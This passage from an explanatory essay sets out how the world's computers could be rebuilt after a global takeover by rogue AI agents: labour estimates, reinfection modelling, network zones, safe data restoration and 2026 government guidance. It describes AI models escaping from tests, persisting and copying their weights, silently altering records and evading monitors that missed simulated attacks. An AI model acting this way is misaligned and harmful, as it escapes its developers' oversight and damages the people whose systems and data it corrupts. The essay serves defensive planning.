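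On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that made Windows computers, about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate, crash at every start. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed before they could receive the correction. Somebody had to start each of these in safe mode and delete one file. Computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed. CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July.

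| | Aramco, 2012 | Maersk, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers affected | 30,000 to 35,000 or more | At least 49,000 | About 8.5 million |
| First large milestone | 12 days | About 10 days | 6 days for 97% |
| Full recovery | About 5 months | 2 to 3 months | Some machines took weeks |
| Help from outside | Disk factories | Shops, thousands of staff, other companies' networks | A tested fix, published online |

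Each recovery relied on an outside world where shops were open, factories were running and nobody suspected the software suppliers' products. In all three cases, the affected machines were also easy to identify because they had stopped working. A crew cleaning up after a rogue AI would have to suspect working computers too, so it would have far more machines to process.

### The labour

If each of the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage took 20 minutes to repair, the repairs took about 2.8 million hours in total. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 1,400 years of work for one person.

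A worldwide rebuild would be far larger. Rebuilding two billion computers at an hour each would take two billion hours, or a year's work for a million people. That is nearly a fifth of the world's cybersecurity workforce, which ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimated at about 5.5 million in 2024. Deloitte's figure for Maersk's recovery is 60,000 laptops in five weeks, or about 626,000 a year. At that rate, cleaning two billion computers in a year would take about 3,200 such operations at once.

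An hour per computer is a guess, and the true figure depends heavily on the remedy. If one person tended 20 computers at a time, as in Maersk's cafeteria, each would take about three minutes of that person's time, and the total would fall to 50,000 people working for a year. But that method covers only wiping and reinstalling. If technicians also had to open each of the world's 1.5 billion PCs and rewrite its firmware chip, at an extra half-hour each, that would occupy another 375,000 people for a year, not counting travel.

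Much of this work does not require specialists. Maersk trained sales and support staff to set up PCs from a prepared installation, which freed the technical staff for harder problems.

Copying the clean software would be less of an obstacle. If each clean computer helped to clean one more every day, the total would double daily and grow from ten to more than two billion in 28 days. Workers, chip programmers, blank discs and transport would run short well before then. Rapid copying would also spread any fault in the first disc to every later one, so several sites should test that disc before anyone duplicates it, and crews should check each copy against the printed hash.

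### Reinfection and zones

Cleaning crews will miss some infected machines. If they wrongly pass only 0.1 percent of ten billion devices as clean, ten million infected devices will go back into use.

Whether those devices start another outbreak depends on how many others each one infects. Suppose each would infect five others if every other device were vulnerable. If a share *p* of devices is immune to the attack, each infected device infects 5 × (1 − *p*) others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is less than one, so *p* must be above 80 percent. A machine that a crew has cleaned but not patched isn't immune, because the attack still works on it.

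| Share immune | Others that each device infects | New infections in the fifth round, starting from 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 320 million |
| 70% | 1.5 | About 76 million |
| 80% | 1 | 10 million |
| 90% | 0.5 | About 310,000 |

The calculation does not account for a large outbreak eventually running out of targets. It also treats immunity as fixed, although an AI that finds new bugs can make patched machines vulnerable again. The laboratory worm described earlier did something close to this when it used flaws that became public after its model was trained.

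Recovery teams can also limit which devices can reach one another, which reduces the average number of others that an infected device infects from five. If each device can contact only a tenth as many others as before, and infections fall in proportion, an infected device will infect 0.5 others on average, even if none of them is immune. This is the main reason for reconnecting by zones, which are groups of devices whose only link to the outside is a gateway.

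The size of the zones matters. If errors are independent, the chance that a zone of *n* devices contains no infected one is 0.999^*n*:

- 100 devices: about 90 percent
- 1,000 devices: about 37 percent
- 10,000 devices: about 1 in 22,000

A hospital ward or a single office could be a sensible first zone, but a whole city would be too large because it would almost certainly include infected devices. Cleaning errors may also cluster by hardware model. If the procedure misses an implant in one model of disk, every zone that uses that model could remain infected, so crews should examine a sample of each model more thoroughly before joining zones that share it.

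A trial period before joining two zones would catch malware that spreads at once, but not an implant that stays dormant until the wider network returns, so the gateway has to be designed as if either side may be infected. A power station might exchange only a few numbers with its neighbour, such as voltage and output, in a fixed format, and reject everything else. Where information needs to flow only one way, a cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other can enforce this physically. Operators also need to be able to cut each link by hand without stopping the service inside the zone.

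The earlier recoveries support this approach. Aramco kept producing oil because its control networks were isolated. At Maersk, some IT managers had warned in 2016 that malware could spread widely because the company had not divided its network enough. The company approved a redesign but never carried it out.

### Restoring data

People will want their documents, photographs and records back, and these can carry the infection into clean machines. A file can contain a program that its owner doesn't expect, such as a macro in a spreadsheet. A file can also exploit a bug in the program that opens it. In 2023, for example, a flaw in a common library for decoding WebP images let attackers run code on a victim's computer.

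| Data | What it can carry | Safer way to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text and simple tables | False entries, or formulas that a spreadsheet program might run | Check every character and field length with a short program |
| Photographs and scans | Data that exploits a bug in the image decoder | Decode on a disposable machine and pass on only the raw pixels |
| Office documents and PDFs | Macros, scripts, embedded files | Extract the text, or turn each page into an image |
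| Databases | Stored programs, false records | Export the rows as text and load them into a newly written structure |
| Device settings | Extra accounts, backdoors | Type them in again from a printed record |
| Programs and whole-disk backups | Malicious code of any kind | Rebuild them instead |

Converting pages to pixels works well because raw pixels are simple. A page 1,000 pixels wide and 1,400 high, at three bytes per pixel, takes up exactly 4.2 million bytes. The clean computer only has to check the dimensions and the length, since every value of those bytes is a valid colour. A malicious document could at worst produce a misleading picture. The Qubes operating system has a PDF converter that works this way, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains a similar tool for journalists, Dangerzone. The converted page takes up more space, and people can't edit or search it until they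 run text recognition on it.

These conversions remove hidden programs but leave false information in place. An AI could have changed a patient's drug dose or a supplier's bank account number without adding any code. To find such changes, staff have to compare records from different places. A bank can check its balances against customers' printed statements, and a hospital can check a prescription against the pharmacy's copy. A database backup from before the cut-off date is a good starting point, but later entries still need checking. Maersk could use backups three to seven days old because NotPetya destroyed computers, which made the attack obvious, but an intruder that stayed hidden might have altered backups for months.

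Photographs could also hide small pieces of an AI's weights, but the pieces are harmless without a program to reassemble them. Recovery teams can therefore let most people keep their pictures and concentrate on removing the programs.

### Which remedy for which device

With so many devices and so few crews, planners have to decide where a wipe is enough and where more laborious remedies are worth the time.

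| Device | First choice | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Wipe it by a full restore from the boot ROM, using a clean computer | Its boot ROM has a flaw that stored data can trigger, or no signed software is available |
| Home or office PC | Wipe it and rebuild from a disc, and reflash first if it has an important role | It has an important role, and no reference copy of its firmware exists |
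| Server | Reflash the main firmware and management controller, then rebuild | Nobody can rewrite the management controller from outside |
| Router, firewall or mail filter | Replace it, or reflash the chip directly if there is no replacement | As soon as a trustworthy one is available |
| Industrial controller | Reflash it through a direct cable and reload its program from a checked copy | The firmware is damaged beyond repair, or the chip is locked |
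| Camera, printer or smart appliance | Leave it disconnected | People cannot manage without it |

Phones would be relatively easy to restore because many makers already provide signed software for the whole device, and shops could do this in large numbers. The process depends on the maker's servers and signing keys, so manufacturers would have to recover first.

It is better to reflash only the PCs that handle money, keys, medical equipment or other machines. Reflashing every PC would be safest, but it would delay everything else. An ordinary home PC can begin with a clean installation from a disc and stay in an outer zone with access to a few services. Some of these PCs will still have implants, so the zones have to be designed to account for them.

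Even cheap routers and firewalls warrant extra caution, because they carry other machines' traffic and attackers have repeatedly hidden implants in them. If new ones are scarce, an old PC with two network cards and a rebuilt operating system can serve as a router.

Keeping industrial controllers working matters more than replacing them with new ones. While crews reflash the controllers, the operator should run the plant by hand where that is safe and return controllers to service one at a time. The program that controls the pumps or valves also needs checking, because an altered program can damage equipment even on a controller with clean firmware. An engineer can compare the program with a printed listing and test it with the machinery disconnected.

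### What governments have prepared

Official guidance for a rogue-AI incident is new and covers only part of the problem. In October 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models escaped from tests, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for advanced AI. The document gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

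Some of the practices would make a later clean-up easier. Developers should find and restrict the places where an agent could persist, especially any route for copying model weights, and should use computing infrastructure only once where possible. They should also hold drills that include recovery. The agencies mention "clean recovery baselines", which correspond to reference copies, as an existing good practice.

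The recovery stage consists of one practice, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", which covers when a developer may restart its agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that executives should, under the guidance, take a more personal part in such decisions once they know the risks. This addresses OpenAI's mistake in July, when it resumed testing two days after discovering an intrusion. Developers should also coordinate with affected parties, but the ten practices do not include a procedure for a company or country whose computers the agents have entered.

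Smith and colleagues report that many participants in the RAND exercise mentioned earlier thought current capabilities would be insufficient against a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They feared that the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They prioritised faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The exercise shows what officials might ask for, but it didn't test whether any recovery plan would work.

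DARPA, the US military research agency, tested part of the problem on real equipment. It funded tools for restarting a power grid during a cyberattack and tried them on Plum Island, off Long Island, where utility crews had to restart an isolated grid while another team attacked its control systems. This test was closer to a worldwide recovery than any office exercise, although the crews could still bring in clean equipment from the mainland.

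Some countries have prepared for parts of such a crisis. Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which protects them from a disaster at home but not necessarily from an intruder on both networks. Sweden's central bank has worked with banks and shops to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card during an interruption of up to seven days. US electricity companies share spare transformers, which are slow to replace. No government is publicly known to keep a national stockpile of clean computers, chip programmers, verified firmware and printed bootstrap seeds for rebuilding after a worldwide intrusion.

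The FBI's Countershift programme is also meant to keep essential services running, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). It focuses on helping organisations prepare for intrusions and report them quickly.

### Who certifies the seed and the keys?

A bootstrap seed needs very little certification, because any country's experts can inspect it and repeat the build. A country that distrusts American processors could run the build on its own processors and still produce files for an ordinary PC. These files should match everyone else's bit for bit.

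Signing keys are different, because no inspection can show who has a copy of a private key or how its holder will use it. Someone has to hold the keys, and a country that controlled them could send malicious updates to every device that accepts those keys.

States have good historical reasons for suspicion. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to governments around the world. After a worldwide intrusion, states might also disagree about its cause. If the United States believed that China had released the AI, it would be unlikely to accept Chinese keys, and China could suspect that an American offer of clean software was a second attack.

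The internet's naming system offers a partial model. ICANN, which coordinates the system, keeps its main signing key at two guarded sites in the United States. It uses the key in filmed ceremonies that at least three of seven volunteers from different countries must attend. A recovery key could go further by requiring signatures from, say, five of nine countries, so that no group of four or fewer could sign alone. But any five countries could then block an urgent repair by refusing to sign.

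Rival states may prefer to keep their own keys and share only hashes. Each would build the same software from the same source and publish the hashes in a public log. A difference would show that at least one side had a fault or an intruder, and neither would have to install the other's files. This works for open software that builds reproducibly. It is much harder for commercial products, as Britain found through the centre it set up to examine equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because inspectors had trouble confirming that the source code they reviewed had produced the software in use.

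Countries could reconnect before agreeing on everything. Two rivals could exchange bank payments or shipping records in a simple format through gateways, while each treated the other's network as infected.

### Recovery planning or prevention?

The best argument for spending the money on prevention is that recovery planning helps only in the narrow range of outcomes where an AI takes over most of the world's computers and people can still stop it. A small incident doesn't need a worldwide rebuild, and an AI powerful enough to take over that many computers might never lose control of them.

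Prevention also has more immediate benefits. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security experts expect established controls to manage much of the danger from AI hacking. A November 2026 CISA alert partly supports this view. According to Zurier, it found that criminals' AI tools make attacks faster and more numerous but still exploit the same kinds of vulnerabilities. Patching and dividing networks would therefore reduce ordinary cybercrime as well as the risk from a rogue AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also work against a government or company that misused one.

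However, prevention has already failed on a small scale, and the monitoring meant to improve it is incomplete. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that in one Anthropic test, the company's monitors missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI expects to do better and says its new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. People would still need to act on such a warning in time.

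The same stocks of clean software, paper instructions and spare equipment would also help after a faulty update or a destructive attack by a state. NotPetya wiped about a tenth of Ukraine's computers, according to one senior official's estimate in WIRED. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy.

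Publishing a recovery plan could help an AI defeat it by revealing which archives to alter and which staff to bribe. Planners can keep some site locations secret, but the essential parts of the plan shouldn't depend on secrecy. A remote AI can't change a sealed disc from 2023 just because it knows which library has it. The plan would be more useful to an AI trying to corrupt the next set of discs, so teams need to keep the old sets when they make new ones.

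Minimal preparation would be relatively cheap. If a kit of old computers, chip programmers, discs and printed listings cost $50,000, a hundred kits would cost $5 million, or 2 percent of Maersk's lowest estimate of its loss. Trained staff and regular drills would cost more, but drills are necessary to find gaps before an attack. Maersk learned only after its attack that its domain controllers had no separate backup.
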